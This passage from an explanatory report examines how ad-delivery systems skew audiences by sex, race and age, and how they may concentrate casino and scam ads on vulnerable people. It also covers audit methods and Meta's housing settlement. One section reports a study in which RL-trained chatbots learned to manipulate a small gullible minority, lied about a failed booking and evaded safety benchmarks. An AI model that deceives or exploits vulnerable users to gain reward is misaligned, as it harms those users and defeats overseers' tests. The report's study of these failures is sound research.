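| Man's name and woman's name | 32.9% and 30.1% | No |
| $80 phone and $924 phone | 33.9% and 29.1% | No |

The kinds of product advertised didn't differ significantly by age or sex, but TikTok's ad system may still treat men and women differently. The test accounts signalled sex only through names such as Jacob and Emily, which TikTok may ignore. They also liked videos at random, so they lacked the habits that would let software infer a real person's sex.

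Fake accounts can also differ a lot by chance. In a related experiment by Sabri and colleagues, ads made up 26.0% of the videos on one account and 20.2% on another with the same name, age and behaviour. That gap is almost as large as the one between the age groups, so even the statistically significant result from the 24 accounts needs repeating.

On TikTok, ads shown on the cheapest phones offered a median discount of 45%, compared with 20% on the most expensive phones. TikTok lets advertisers target people by the price of their phone, so the shops may have chosen to show different discounts to different phone owners. AdFisher's 2015 results also couldn't separate advertisers' choices from the platform's. Tests with fake accounts also can't measure how many women a job ad failed to reach, because the accounts record only the ads they receive.

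### Which part of the system causes the skew?

The paired-ad tests show that Facebook's delivery system can send ads with the same targeting, budget and schedule to audiences that differ by sex and race. They don't identify which component is responsible, because a tester sees only the final audience.

The results with the transparent pictures imply that at least one component used information from the image, but it could have been retrieval, the action-rate model or the quality score.

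It is harder to tell whether the bidder contributes to a difference in audiences. Both ads in a pair face the same market prices, but they don't necessarily make the same bids. Suppose λ is 2.5 and prices are the invented ones from earlier, $7.50 per thousand impressions for men and $9.50 for women. An ad with a predicted click rate of 2% for everyone bids $8 and reaches only men. An ad with a rate of 2.5% for everyone bids $10 and reaches both sexes. The audiences differ even though neither ad's predicted click rate varies by sex. Given equal budgets and enough time, a good bidder would adjust λ until both ads bid about the same amount, but a test that lasts only a day may end before that happens.

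This effect can't explain the most extreme results. If women cost more to reach, raising the bid moves women's share of an ad's audience toward their share of people online, but not above it. An ad for supermarket jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, so some component must have scored it differently for women and men. A gap of a few points, like those between the colleges' neutral ads, could have come from the predictions, the bidder or both.

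None of these tests can show whether any component used reinforcement learning. Meta's published account of tuning its bidding formula with RL dates from 2023, after the Facebook experiments of 2019 and 2021, and Google hasn't said whether RL sets bids in campaigns like the state agency's. To measure how an RL bidder changes who sees the ads, someone would have to run the same ads under the old and new bidders on randomly divided traffic and compare the audiences. Meta ran this kind of comparison before launching its RL-tuned formula, but it reported only performance results.

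## Can it learn to seek out people who are easy to exploit?

Equal treatment is not always the right goal, because some ads, unlike job ads, can harm people who see them often. If problem gamblers make up 1% of a casino ad's eligible audience and receive 1% of its impressions, the ad has no skew against that baseline. It may still do them serious harm, and a platform could reasonably decide not to show it to them at all.

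The evidence is also different, because people can save the scam and casino ads they receive but can't collect job ads they were never shown. Several of the studies below rely on volunteers who saved such ads.

### Finding problem gamblers without looking for them

Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave an early version of the argument in a 2017 talk, transcribed by digitalcast. She described a hypothetical system that sells tickets to Las Vegas and learns that they are easier to sell to people with bipolar disorder who are about to enter a manic phase. People tend to overspend and gamble compulsively during a manic phase.

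An invented example shows how it could happen. A casino will pay $10 for each deposit, and 100,000 adults fit its targeting, including 1,000 problem gamblers. Each impression has a 1% chance of leading to a deposit if the viewer is a problem gambler and a 0.1% chance otherwise. The platform doesn't know who has a gambling problem, but it knows who clicked on several betting ads after midnight this week. Suppose 40% of the problem gamblers did so, and 0.5% of everyone else.

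| Clicked on betting ads after midnight? | People | Problem gamblers | Average chance of a deposit | Bid per thousand impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 895 | 400 | 0.50% | $50 |
| No | 99,105 | 600 | 0.11% | $10.50 |

If a thousand impressions cost $12, the ad reaches only the 895 people in the first row. Problem gamblers make up 45% of that audience but 1% of the people the casino was willing to reach. To select this audience, the software needed only an accurate estimate of who would make a deposit.

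The same could happen to people in debt with loan ads, to sick people with ads for miracle cures, and to past scam victims with ads for new scams. But it happens only if the vulnerability makes people more likely to do what the advertiser is paying for. People in debt may click on more loan ads and then fail the credit check, so a lender that pays for clicks would reach more of them than one that pays for approved loans. Similarly, minors may install a game but have no card to buy anything in it. An honest company also loses money on refunds and complaints, and could include those losses in the goal it gives the platform, but a scammer has no reason to do so.

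Reinforcement learning might make this worse by timing ads. A system rewarded for a whole week's deposits could learn that an ad brings in the most deposits just after a gambler has lost money. This is speculation, and a simpler model with up-to-date information on each person might learn much the same thing.

### Who sees the worst ads

The most detailed study of real users is by Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*. Muhammad Ali also led the 2019 experiments with job and housing ads. This time the researchers paid 132 Facebook users to install a browser extension that recorded their ads for three months, and then sorted 32,587 of the ads by hand. They classed four kinds as problematic:

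- deceptive ads, including likely scams
- clickbait
- ads for things that Facebook's rules appeared to prohibit
- ads on sensitive subjects, such as loans, gambling and weight loss

Participants disliked between 44% and 50% of the ads of each kind, compared with 29% of ordinary product ads.

Problematic ads made up about 12% of what the average participant saw, but some people's share was more than three times the median. 36 people received 80% of the impressions of deceptive ads, while 60 people received 80% of the impressions of ordinary ads, so heavy use of Facebook explains only part of the concentration.

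The share of problematic ads was 5.1 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones. Advertisers caused some of this, because they included older people more often when targeting deceptive ads and clickbait than when targeting ordinary ads. Ali and colleagues therefore looked separately at ads that advertisers had targeted at all US adults, which made up 22% of the problematic ads. Among those broadly targeted ads, the age gap was 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 13). Hispanic participants also saw 2.8 points more deceptive ads within this set, but there were only 16 of them. Women saw fewer problematic ads than men, mainly because they saw fewer financial ads, some of which were for useful things like savings accounts.

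Ali and colleagues conclude that Facebook's delivery algorithms caused the gaps in who saw the untargeted ads. The algorithms must have been involved, but they needn't have predicted that older people would fall for clickbait. If shops bid less to reach older people, a clickbait ad with a low bid would win more of those auctions even if everyone were equally likely to click. The researchers couldn't see bids or budgets, so they couldn't rule this out. "Older" here means anyone from their early forties up, and most people of that age aren't especially easy to exploit. The study didn't measure debt, illness or addiction.

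The best recent numbers on gambling ads come from Ireland. Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Gambling adverts on social media reach 2.3 times more men than women*, took 411 ads by licensed betting companies from Meta's public Ad Library in early 2025. The ads reached 12.7 million men and 5.5 million women, counting a person once for each ad that reached them. Only 91 of the ads targeted men alone, and the rest still reached about two men for every woman.

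Among Irish people aged 25 to 34, 1.3% of men are high-risk gamblers, compared with 0.2% of women. The ads went mostly to men, the sex with more gambling problems. But young Irish men are also more likely to bet at all, so software targeting ordinary customers would have reached the same audience. The library gives the age and sex of the people reached, but not whether they have a gambling problem.

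Two Australian projects studied people at risk more directly by asking volunteers for their Facebook data. University of Queensland's *Facebook ads targeting people at risk of harm under scrutiny* (2024) describes a pilot study in which people who were trying to cut down on drinking or gambling, or recovering from harm, saw many ads for both. FARE, an Australian charity that works to reduce alcohol harm, reports in *Facebook, alcohol and gambling companies target ads at Australians* that Facebook had assigned 89 different advertising interests related to alcohol and gambling to the ten people who shared their data. With ten people and no comparison group, the pilot can't show that they saw more of these ads than other Australians who drink or bet.

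In the other project, FARE reports that alcohol ads appeared in the feeds of 93% of its 54 participants aged 16 and 17. In Britain, the Gambling Commission found in 2025 that 49% of young people recalled seeing gambling ads or promotions every week on social media, and 43% on television. A television channel can't choose an ad for each viewer, so high exposure among minors doesn't show that an algorithm is targeting them.

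### A click on one scam brings more

A November 2025 article by Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, described internal Meta documents. Meta estimated in December 2024 that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. It estimated the revenue from them at about $7 billion a year. Under a separate estimate, a wider set of ads, for scams and banned goods, would bring in 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

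According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are also likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalization system is designed to match ads to a user's interests. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the argument, since it comes from the company that runs the system. It also follows from the auction formula. A click on a fake investment ad raises the estimated chance that the person will click on the next one, which raises that ad's total value for that person only. Reuters did not report how many more scam ads these people see.

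Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true share was lower because many of the ads counted were legitimate, but he did not give a corrected number. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. His reply, as Reuters reported it, did not address who receives the scam ads.

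One of Meta's remedies could concentrate scam ads on the people most likely to click. Reuters reported that Meta bans an advertiser only when its software is at least 95% certain of fraud, and makes advertisers it suspects with less certainty pay more to win an auction. Suppose a suspected scam ad bids $2 per click and, ignoring ad quality, wins when its bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click is above 0.06. It reaches everyone whose predicted chance of a click is above 3%. If the penalty halves the value of its bid, it reaches only people above 6%. That might cut its audience from 100 people in every thousand to ten, but those ten would be the most likely to click. Stone said that tests after the change found fewer scam reports, which suggests that the penalty reduced the total harm, but we can't tell from this whether the remaining ads went to easier victims.

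Several lawsuits in 2026 have made this accusation directly. In *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), Santa Clara County, California, accuses Meta of steering fraudulent ads to the most vulnerable people. The county argues that Meta's software learns from past engagement, so a person who has responded to a cryptocurrency scam will see more of them. It cites the Reuters articles and Meta's own descriptions of its ad technology, including Meta's statement that its newer ad model, GEM, can learn from a much longer history of each user's activity. Meta disputes the county's claims, according to the Mountain View Voice.

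Rhode Island sued Meta in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reports that the state's examples include an ad offering to reverse Alzheimer's disease within 45 days. Meta's Ad Library contained more than 2,000 versions of it. The ad shows that scammers want to reach the ill and their families, but not whether Meta's software helped the scammers find them.

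*Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads* (Richards, 2026) describes a case from November in which Sean Evans is alleged to have put about $50,000 into a fake investment firm after seeing its ad on Facebook. Evans then allegedly began to see ads offering to recover lost cryptocurrency, some of which impersonated a real law firm, and lost $800,000 across the two scams. Even if the allegations are accurate, the recovery ads could have reached Evans in two ways. Meta's software may have predicted that Evans would respond, or the scammers may have uploaded a list of earlier victims' email addresses, as any advertiser can do with its customers.

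### An experiment with chatbots

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows RL singling out a small vulnerable group, but with chatbots instead of ads. The researchers trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers called gameable, gave good ratings for encouragement to give in.

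The chatbot saw a short description of each user. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions of gameable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. The model had safety training and behaved well in this setting before the experiment. No one told it to look for gullible people, but it got the most reward by treating the two groups differently.

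Standard safety tests didn't detect the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The benchmarks' questions didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

The fixes they tried did not work well either:

- **More safety training.** Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.
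- **Filtering.** A second model removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot had learned to lie that a failed travel booking had succeeded. The lies stopped, and the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead.

Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that RL could teach models to convince human raters that wrong answers were right. That supports the general idea that RL exploits weaknesses in its feedback, but it doesn't test whether a model can pick out an unusually gullible minority of real people.

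An ad bidder also differs greatly from the chatbot, which read a description of each person and wrote its own message. A bidder that adjusts one λ for a whole campaign can do neither. A system that chooses the ad for each viewer is more like the chatbot, especially if software also writes the ads. The Santa Clara complaint quotes a Reuters reporter who drafted a fake investment ad to test Meta's tools. The tools generated ten variations, including one that asked whether the reader was tired of living "paycheck to paycheck", and offered to test them all and spend the money on the ones that performed best. The reporter declined, so nobody knows who would have seen that line, but it would probably have done best with people who were short of money.

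The therapy chatbot also got its reward after a single reply, so it didn't need to plan ahead. By the definitions used for bidders, this makes it closer to a contextual bandit than to full RL. A platform therefore couldn't rule out the problem just by avoiding systems that plan over days or weeks. When the researchers tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly, which they attribute to unstable training.

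### Which steps have evidence behind them?

The first four of these statements must be true for an ad system to exploit a vulnerable group in this way. The last matters only for deciding whether reinforcement learning is to blame.

| Statement | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people respond more | In earlier research cited by Petrovskaya and colleagues, at-risk gamblers were likelier to say that promotions had increased their gambling | Actual responses, and groups other than gamblers |
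| The platform's data reveal the vulnerability | Facebook attached alcohol and gambling interests to people trying to cut down | How well such interests separate an addiction from a hobby |
| Delivery follows past responses | Meta's internal documents on scam ads | The size of the effect |
| Vulnerable people receive more harmful ads | The age gap in Ali and colleagues' untargeted ads | Any direct measure of vulnerability, and the bids |
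| RL produces the effect | Williams and colleagues' simulated users | A test on an ad system |

The fourth point is the weakest. There is good evidence that ad systems show people more of what they have clicked on, and this probably leads some problem gamblers to see more casino ads. But we can't infer from how the software works whether they see 10% more or ten times as many.

### Why these groups are harder to audit than sex or race

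Ad platforms report the sex of an ad's audience, and researchers have worked out its racial makeup from voter records, but there is no public list of people with gambling problems to match against the audience. Some countries keep registers of people who have asked betting companies to turn them away, but uploading one to an ad platform would give the platform information that ought to stay private. Platforms also report age, but a 15-year-old who registered with a false birth date counts as an adult. False birth dates also weaken legal protections such as the EU's limits on profiling minors for ads.

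In the Irish data, the ads reached 4.5 million men aged 25 to 34, counting some men more than once. If delivery took no account of gambling problems, about 59,000 of the 4.5 million would be high-risk gamblers. If high-risk gamblers were five times as likely as other men to be reached, the number would be about 280,000. The Ad Library would show 4.5 million in both cases.

Estimating vulnerability from other information works badly for rare conditions. Suppose an ad reaches 2,000 men, of whom 26 are high-risk gamblers, and a test correctly classifies 95% of the high-risk gamblers and 95% of the other men. It would flag about 123 men, four out of five of whom are not high-risk gamblers. If the ad had reached twice as many high-risk gamblers, the test would flag about 147 men. That is only a fifth more, which is hard to tell from chance in an audience of this size.

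People also move in and out of these groups. Someone can become a scam victim in a single day, and a manic phase passes. If a person sees ten times the usual number of casino ads during a two-week crisis and the usual number for the rest of the year, the yearly total is only 35% higher than usual. An auditor who compared yearly totals would greatly underestimate the two-week spike.

Researchers disagree on how many people belong to some of these groups. Petrovskaya and colleagues cite one estimate that 3.3% of Ireland's population are high-risk gamblers and another that there are 40,000, which is less than 1%. If high-risk gamblers made up 2% of an ad's audience, they would be underrepresented by the first estimate and overrepresented by the second. It is also unclear whether to compare the audience with all adults or only with people who gamble. A casino can fairly say that its ads are for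 people who gamble, and problem gamblers are a larger share of that group than of all adults.

The paired-ad test is difficult to use ethically here. Running two job ads doesn't hurt anyone, but running a real scam or casino ad to see whether it reaches vulnerable people would put them at risk. A harmless substitute might not reach the same people, because the delivery system responds to an ad's content and to who has clicked on similar ads before.

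## What can someone with access to the model check?

Outside testers can see that an ad reached more men than women, but not which component was responsible. A platform engineer, or an auditor with the same access, can examine the viewer embeddings, rerun the bidder on old auctions and read every bid. Evidence that the system can tell women from men does not by itself show that it discriminates, because it may still bid the same for both.

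### Does the embedding reveal the group?

The simplest check is called probing. An engineer takes the embeddings of 10,000 people who have stated their sex, trains a simple classifier to predict sex from 8,000 of them, and tests it on the other 2,000. If half of those 2,000 are women, guessing gets about 50% right. A score of 90% means the embedding contains information about sex that a simple formula can extract. In the invented embedding described earlier, where the first number minus the second gave a person's sex, a probe would learn the subtraction and score 100%.

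A high probe score doesn't show that the bidder uses the information. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues point out in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) that, with enough inputs, we can expect to be able to predict any protected trait. Most large ad systems would therefore fail a probe for sex, including any that bid the same for everyone. The information can also serve a good purpose. For example, Meta's Variance Reduction System needs some information about sex in its viewer embeddings to raise bids for women.

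A low score can also mislead. A simple classifier may miss a complicated pattern that later layers of the network can use. Wrong labels also lower the score, which matters for race because platforms usually have to estimate it. If 15% of the labels were wrong, a classifier that identified everyone's race correctly would score 85%.

### Does the same component affect the result?

Datta and colleagues designed a test for what they call proxy use. It looks for a component that is both strongly associated with a protected group and able to change the system's output.

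One of their examples is a bank that considers zip codes when making home loans. If it accepts some mostly white zip codes and some mostly Black ones, it isn't using race, even though zip codes reveal race. A second bank favours white zip codes but hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. Its offers aren't statistically associated with race, but one step in its program separates white areas from Black ones.

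An ad system could produce the same pattern by showing a job ad to 1,000 men who are likely to apply and 1,000 women who are not. The gender report would show an even split, and a test of the audience's make-up would not detect the problem.

The association between a component's output X and group membership Z is:

**d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] ÷ H(X, Z)**

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Z is known. The result is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. To measure influence, the engineer replaces one person's value of X with another randomly chosen person's, keeps everything else the same, and records how often the output changes.

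The earlier bidder offered $10 per thousand impressions for men and $9.70 for women. Suppose one of its components separates the sexes perfectly, so d is 1. A randomly chosen replacement comes from the other sex half the time, so the bid changes in 50% of cases. But if the output is whether the ad wins, and prices are spread evenly between $5 and $15, it changes in only 1.5% of cases. An auditor who ignored influence below 5% would flag the component when measuring bids but dismiss it when measuring wins.

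Datta and colleagues' software checks how strongly each component of a model is associated with a protected trait, such as gender, and how much it influences the model's output. If both measures exceed set thresholds, a person judges whether using that component is acceptable. In one experiment, the researchers removed gender from a dataset of about 48,000 people and trained a decision tree to predict who earned over $50,000, as a stand-in for a loan decision. The tree first checked relationship status, whose values included "husband" and "wife".

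The software works on decision trees and other fairly simple models, but deep neural networks are too large for it. It also examines components one at a time, so it can miss weak proxies that matter only in combination. For a neural network, an engineer could use a probe to find the pattern in the embedding that predicts sex, remove that pattern, and see whether the bids change.

### Rerunning old auctions

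In counterfactual replay, an engineer takes a logged auction, changes one input and runs the bidder again. Suppose the log contains a woman whose embedding is (11, 9). The engineer changes it to (9, 11), which keeps the total at 20 but reverses the difference between the two numbers, which reveals her sex. If the bid rises from $9.70 to $10, the bidder is responding to that difference.

Replay can detect very small differences because it compares two bids for the same impression. A live test might need many thousands of auctions to detect a 30-cent gap reliably, while a single replay measures it exactly. Replaying thousands of auctions then shows how often the gap occurs and how many impressions women lose because of it at the logged prices.

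However, the altered person may not be realistic. If someone's behaviour resembles a man's in one respect and a woman's in every other, the training data may include nobody similar, so the network's bid could be arbitrary. Changing a single weak proxy also has little effect. An engineer could test 101 such proxies separately and find no problem with any of them, even though together they lower the bids for women.

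Counterfactual fairness is a stricter standard. It requires that a woman would have had the same chance of seeing the ad if she were a man. Cimpean and colleagues explain that testing this requires knowing the causal relationships or simulating them accurately. An engineer would need to know how her sex affected the shops she follows and the hours she spends online, but platform records only show which habits go together, not what caused them.

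Replay also becomes less reliable when it predicts audiences instead of single bids. If a campaign bids more for women, it spends its budget sooner, while rivals that lose those auctions keep more of theirs. *Counterfactual simulations for large scale systems with burnout variables* (Heymann, 2025) describes how such effects can cascade from one campaign to another. Rerunning all the auctions in order takes too long on a large platform, so Heymann, who is affiliated with the ad company Criteo, first estimates when each campaign will run out of money. Computers can then process the auctions between those times in parallel. The method ignores some long-term effects, such as an ad becoming less valuable to the advertiser after a person has seen it several times.

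If a bidder adjusts one λ for a whole campaign, replaying a single auction with a different viewer tests only the click predictor, because λ stays the same. To include the effect of RL, the engineer has to replay the whole day and let λ respond to the money spent.

Ad companies have long used methods of this kind to predict performance. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), Bottou, Peters and colleagues tested ways to predict the effects of changes to the ad system on Microsoft's Bing search engine.

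### Estimating a new policy's audience before launch

Off-policy evaluation uses logs from an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. The standard method, importance weighting, gives more weight to logged actions that the new policy is more likely to take:

**Estimate = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ|xᵢ) ÷ μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)**

Here n is the number of logged auctions, xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is the bid and rᵢ is the result. The old policy made that bid with probability μ, and the new policy would make it with probability π. To estimate who would see an ad, the engineer sets rᵢ to 1 if the ad won and 0 if it lost, then does the calculation separately for men and women.

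In this invented example, a thousand impressions cost $7.50 for men and between $7 and $12 for women. The logs contain 1,000 auctions for each sex.

| | Bid of $8 | Bid of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy's probability | 80% | 20% |
| New policy's probability | 20% | 80% |
| Weight | 0.25 | 4 |
| Logged wins, women | 160 | 120 |
| Logged wins, men | 800 | 200 |

The estimated number of wins is 0.25 × 160 + 4 × 120 = 520 for women and 0.25 × 800 + 4 × 200 = 1,000 for men. The new policy would raise women's share of impressions from 22% to 34%, and the engineer can learn this without placing any bids.

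Now suppose the old policy always bid $8 for women. It would have won 200 of the 1,000 auctions, each with a weight of 0.2, so the formula would predict 40 wins, while the true figure is still 520. The other 480 would come from $10 bids, which the logs don't contain, so the formula effectively counts them as zero. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) shows that, in general, the error equals the expected reward from the actions missing from the logs. The method therefore fails for people the old policy never bid enough to reach, who may be the people an auditor cares about most.

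Random changes to the old policy's bids would help only if they were large enough. Meta made random changes to bids to collect training data, and their standard deviation was about 0.05, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). If that means 5% of the bid, such changes would almost never raise an $8 bid to $10.

RL adds another difficulty when an engineer evaluates a whole day of decisions, because the day's weight is the product of the weights for each decision. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to make each of the 96 quarter-hourly choices in a day's log, that day gets a weight of about 9,400, so a few unusual days can determine the estimate.

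Many ad systems don't have usable probabilities. The highest bid usually wins, so the same ads entering the same auction always give the same result. In *Breaking Determinism*, Yeom, Yoon and colleagues (2025) at the South Korean company Naver approximated the missing probabilities with a model that ad companies already use to predict how likely a bid is to win.

In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a model trained on logs to predict how people would respond to the ads a new ranking system would choose. They gave more weight to logged cases that resembled the new system's choices, then corrected the predictions with actual results. In a test with live results for five candidate systems, their best method chose the right one 44% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The test was hard because the candidates performed almost equally well.

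Malmir and colleagues propose estimating how many of a new system's impressions would have little or no precedent in the logs, and running a live test if there are too many. An auditor should calculate this separately for each group. If people over 65 make up 5% of the audience and 80% of their impressions have little or no precedent, those impressions add only four percentage points to the overall figure.

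Off-policy evaluation by group exists outside advertising. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied software that chose when to remind patients to collect prescriptions. Women already collected theirs more often than men, and training the software to maximise total collections widened the gap. The researchers then estimated the gap from the logs during training and limited its size.

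### Searching for hidden subgroups

A system can treat men and women equally overall, and parents and non-parents equally overall, but still neglect mothers. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people:

| Share who saw the job ad | Parents | Not parents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Men | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A system can treat each sex alike and each racial group alike, yet still discriminate against a combination such as Black women. In 2018, Michael Kearns, Seth Neel and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering. Checking every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. With ten yes-or-no traits, any of which an auditor can ignore, there are 59,048 subgroups. About 3,000 of them would show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level by chance, even if the system treated everyone alike. Kearns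 and colleagues instead trained a learning algorithm to search for the worst-treated subgroup. An auditor can run that search on half the data and test the result on the other half to guard against chance findings.

For an RL bidder, it makes sense to include the hour and the remaining budget in the search. For the bidder described earlier, which reached women only after six in the evening, the search would show "women before six" as a subgroup with no impressions.

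The search can use only traits the auditor has data on. Kearns and colleagues also gave larger subgroups more weight, so serious harm to a small subgroup could rank below a minor inequality affecting millions of people.

### Explanations and their failures

Feature attribution is meant to explain a prediction by scoring each input's contribution. A popular method called SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Another, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on similar cases. An engineer could use either to investigate why the system bid less to show an ad to a particular woman.

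Weak proxies can go unnoticed here as well. If 100 facts about a woman together lower the bid by 30 cents, SHAP might attribute 0.3 cents to each, and none would look important. To see the full effect, the engineer would have to know which facts' attributions to add together.

The explanations can also be wrong about the model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested whether the explanations matched how models behaved. SHAP failed 6% of the time on a housing dataset and 26% on a wine dataset, while LIME failed 6% and 20%.

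*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 features inside a neural network with what happened when researchers changed those features. The correlation for importance was only 0.26 in one version of the test and 0.28 in the other. SHAP did not reliably show whether a feature pushed the output up or down in either version. An auditor would need to know this to tell whether a proxy raised or lowered bids to show ads to women.

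Researchers also disagree on what makes an explanation faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines a US bank's proposal to use a form of SHAP to select the reasons it gives people for refusing them credit. The paper argues that accurately representing a model's behaviour can mean several things, so the bank has to justify its choice among them. A company could also deliberately make a discriminatory model look harmless. According to *φ-Table* (2025), earlier research found that people can manipulate explanations without changing a model's predictions.

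Explaining an RL policy is even harder, because each bid also depends on what happens in the rest of the day. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people tried to work out an RL system's goal from four kinds of explanation. They succeeded 53% of the time with the best kind and 35% with the next best.

*BXRL* (2026) proposes explaining recurring behaviours instead of single actions. That would suit an audit, since an engineer could define and measure a behaviour such as "bids less for women when the budget is low". But the paper sets out the problem and leaves the methods to future work.

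### What has anyone tried on real ad systems?

No one seems to have published a study that uses any of these methods to compare how an RL ad bidder treats different groups, though platforms may have run such tests privately.

| Method | What it requires | Closest published use in advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Embeddings and group labels | None known |
| Proxy-use test | The model's code and group labels | None known |
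| Replay | Detailed logs and a working copy of the bidder | RL bidders from Cai and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, for performance only |
| Off-policy evaluation | Logs with enough variety | Malmir and colleagues' ranking systems at Meta, without results by group |
| Subgroup search | Results and several traits for each person | None known |
| Attribution and explainable RL | The ability to query the model | None known for comparing groups |

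Replay and off-policy evaluation are the methods closest to ready for use, because ad companies already use them to predict clicks or revenue. With group labels added, the same software could estimate women's share of impressions, although its estimates would still be poor for people the old policy rarely showed ads to.

*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) notes that researchers have studied fairness much less in systems that learn as they make decisions than in ordinary classifiers. Cimpean and colleagues offer a way to measure unequal treatment over any chosen period of an RL system's history, which could detect a policy that changes during the day. They tested it on simulated hiring and fraud detection.

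### Letting outsiders query the system

All these checks depend on the platform's cooperation. In *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (2022), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann propose a way for outside auditors to test a platform's relevance scores, such as Meta's estimated action rates. It has four steps:

1. The auditor uploads an ad and a list of people whose sex or race the auditor knows, preferably volunteers.
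2. The platform calculates each person's relevance score, keeping conditions such as the time of day the same for everyone.
3. The platform counts how many people in each group received each score, adds random noise to the counts and sends them to the auditor.
4. The auditor compares the groups. For a job ad, the comparison covers only people qualified for the job.

Platforms object to outside audits on grounds of privacy and trade secrecy. Privacy is a real concern because a high score for an ad about disability insurance suggests that a person is disabled. The noise in the third step provides differential privacy, a guarantee that including any one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. With ε at 0.2, the factor is 1.22 and the noise changes each count by an average of five people. Repeated audits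 of the same people weaken the protection, so the platform would have to limit the number of audits.

Noise also means that the auditor needs more people. If α is the largest acceptable gap between groups, the required number of qualified people in each group is:

**n ≥ (8 ÷ α²) × ln(3 × number of groups × number of possible scores ÷ δ)**

Here δ is the allowed chance of error. For two groups, 100 possible scores, a 20-point gap and a 5% chance of error, the auditor needs 1,879 people per group, compared with 450 without the noise. For a five-point gap, the auditor needs about 30,000 per group, far more than most volunteer projects could recruit.

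This definition of the gap can miss large differences because it compares the share of each group that receives exactly the same score. If women's scores were spread evenly from 1 to 50 and men's from 51 to 100, the largest gap would be two percentage points, and the system would pass a 20-point test. For scores on a continuous scale, Imana and colleagues suggest comparing the share of each group above a given score. That comparison would also reveal the difference in this example, because every man and no woman would score above 50.

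Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to this proposal than to a proxy-use test, which requires the model's code. Under the proposal, the platform gives the auditor only a few histograms of noisy counts and doesn't share its code, training data or model. The histograms would still reveal some information about the system, but a rival would struggle to copy an ad model from them.

A bigger problem is that the auditor can't confirm the platform ran the same model it uses for real ads. Imana and colleagues argue that legal penalties would discourage cheating. Honest mistakes can also ruin an audit. Facebook once accidentally gave outside researchers faulty data, which undermined studies based on it. Auditors could buy some paired ads as a partial check on the scores.

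Relevance scores exclude competition from other advertisers, so a gap in them can be clearly attributed to the platform's predictions. For the same reason, they can't be used to detect a skew that arises because women cost more to reach and the bidder's λ is too high. Auditing an RL system that sets a separate bid for each person would also require the platform to supply noisy counts of bids.

Imana and colleagues did not build the system, leaving that to future work with a platform. *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025), from xD in the US government, describes a related prototype for checking a model's performance across demographic groups without access to the sensitive data.

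## What happened when a platform used reinforcement learning to correct skew?

In 2022 Meta agreed with the US government to build software that would measure each housing ad's audience and correct any skew while the ad was still running. Meta trained this software, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), with reinforcement learning (RL). The VRS is the best-documented case of RL changing how many women or Black people see an ad, although its aim was to make audiences more equal.

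### The 2022 settlement

In August 2018 a senior US housing official filed a complaint alleging that Facebook's targeting options and delivery system broke the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department took the case to court on 21 June 2022, accusing Meta of disparate treatment, for designing algorithms that relied on protected traits, and disparate impact, for the algorithms' effects. Meta settled the same day and denied wrongdoing in the agreement, and no court ruled on the accusations.

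Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time. It also had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and build VRS. The agreement would lapse unless the two sides set targets for VRS by the end of 2022. They did so in January 2023, after a short extension, and the deal kept Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

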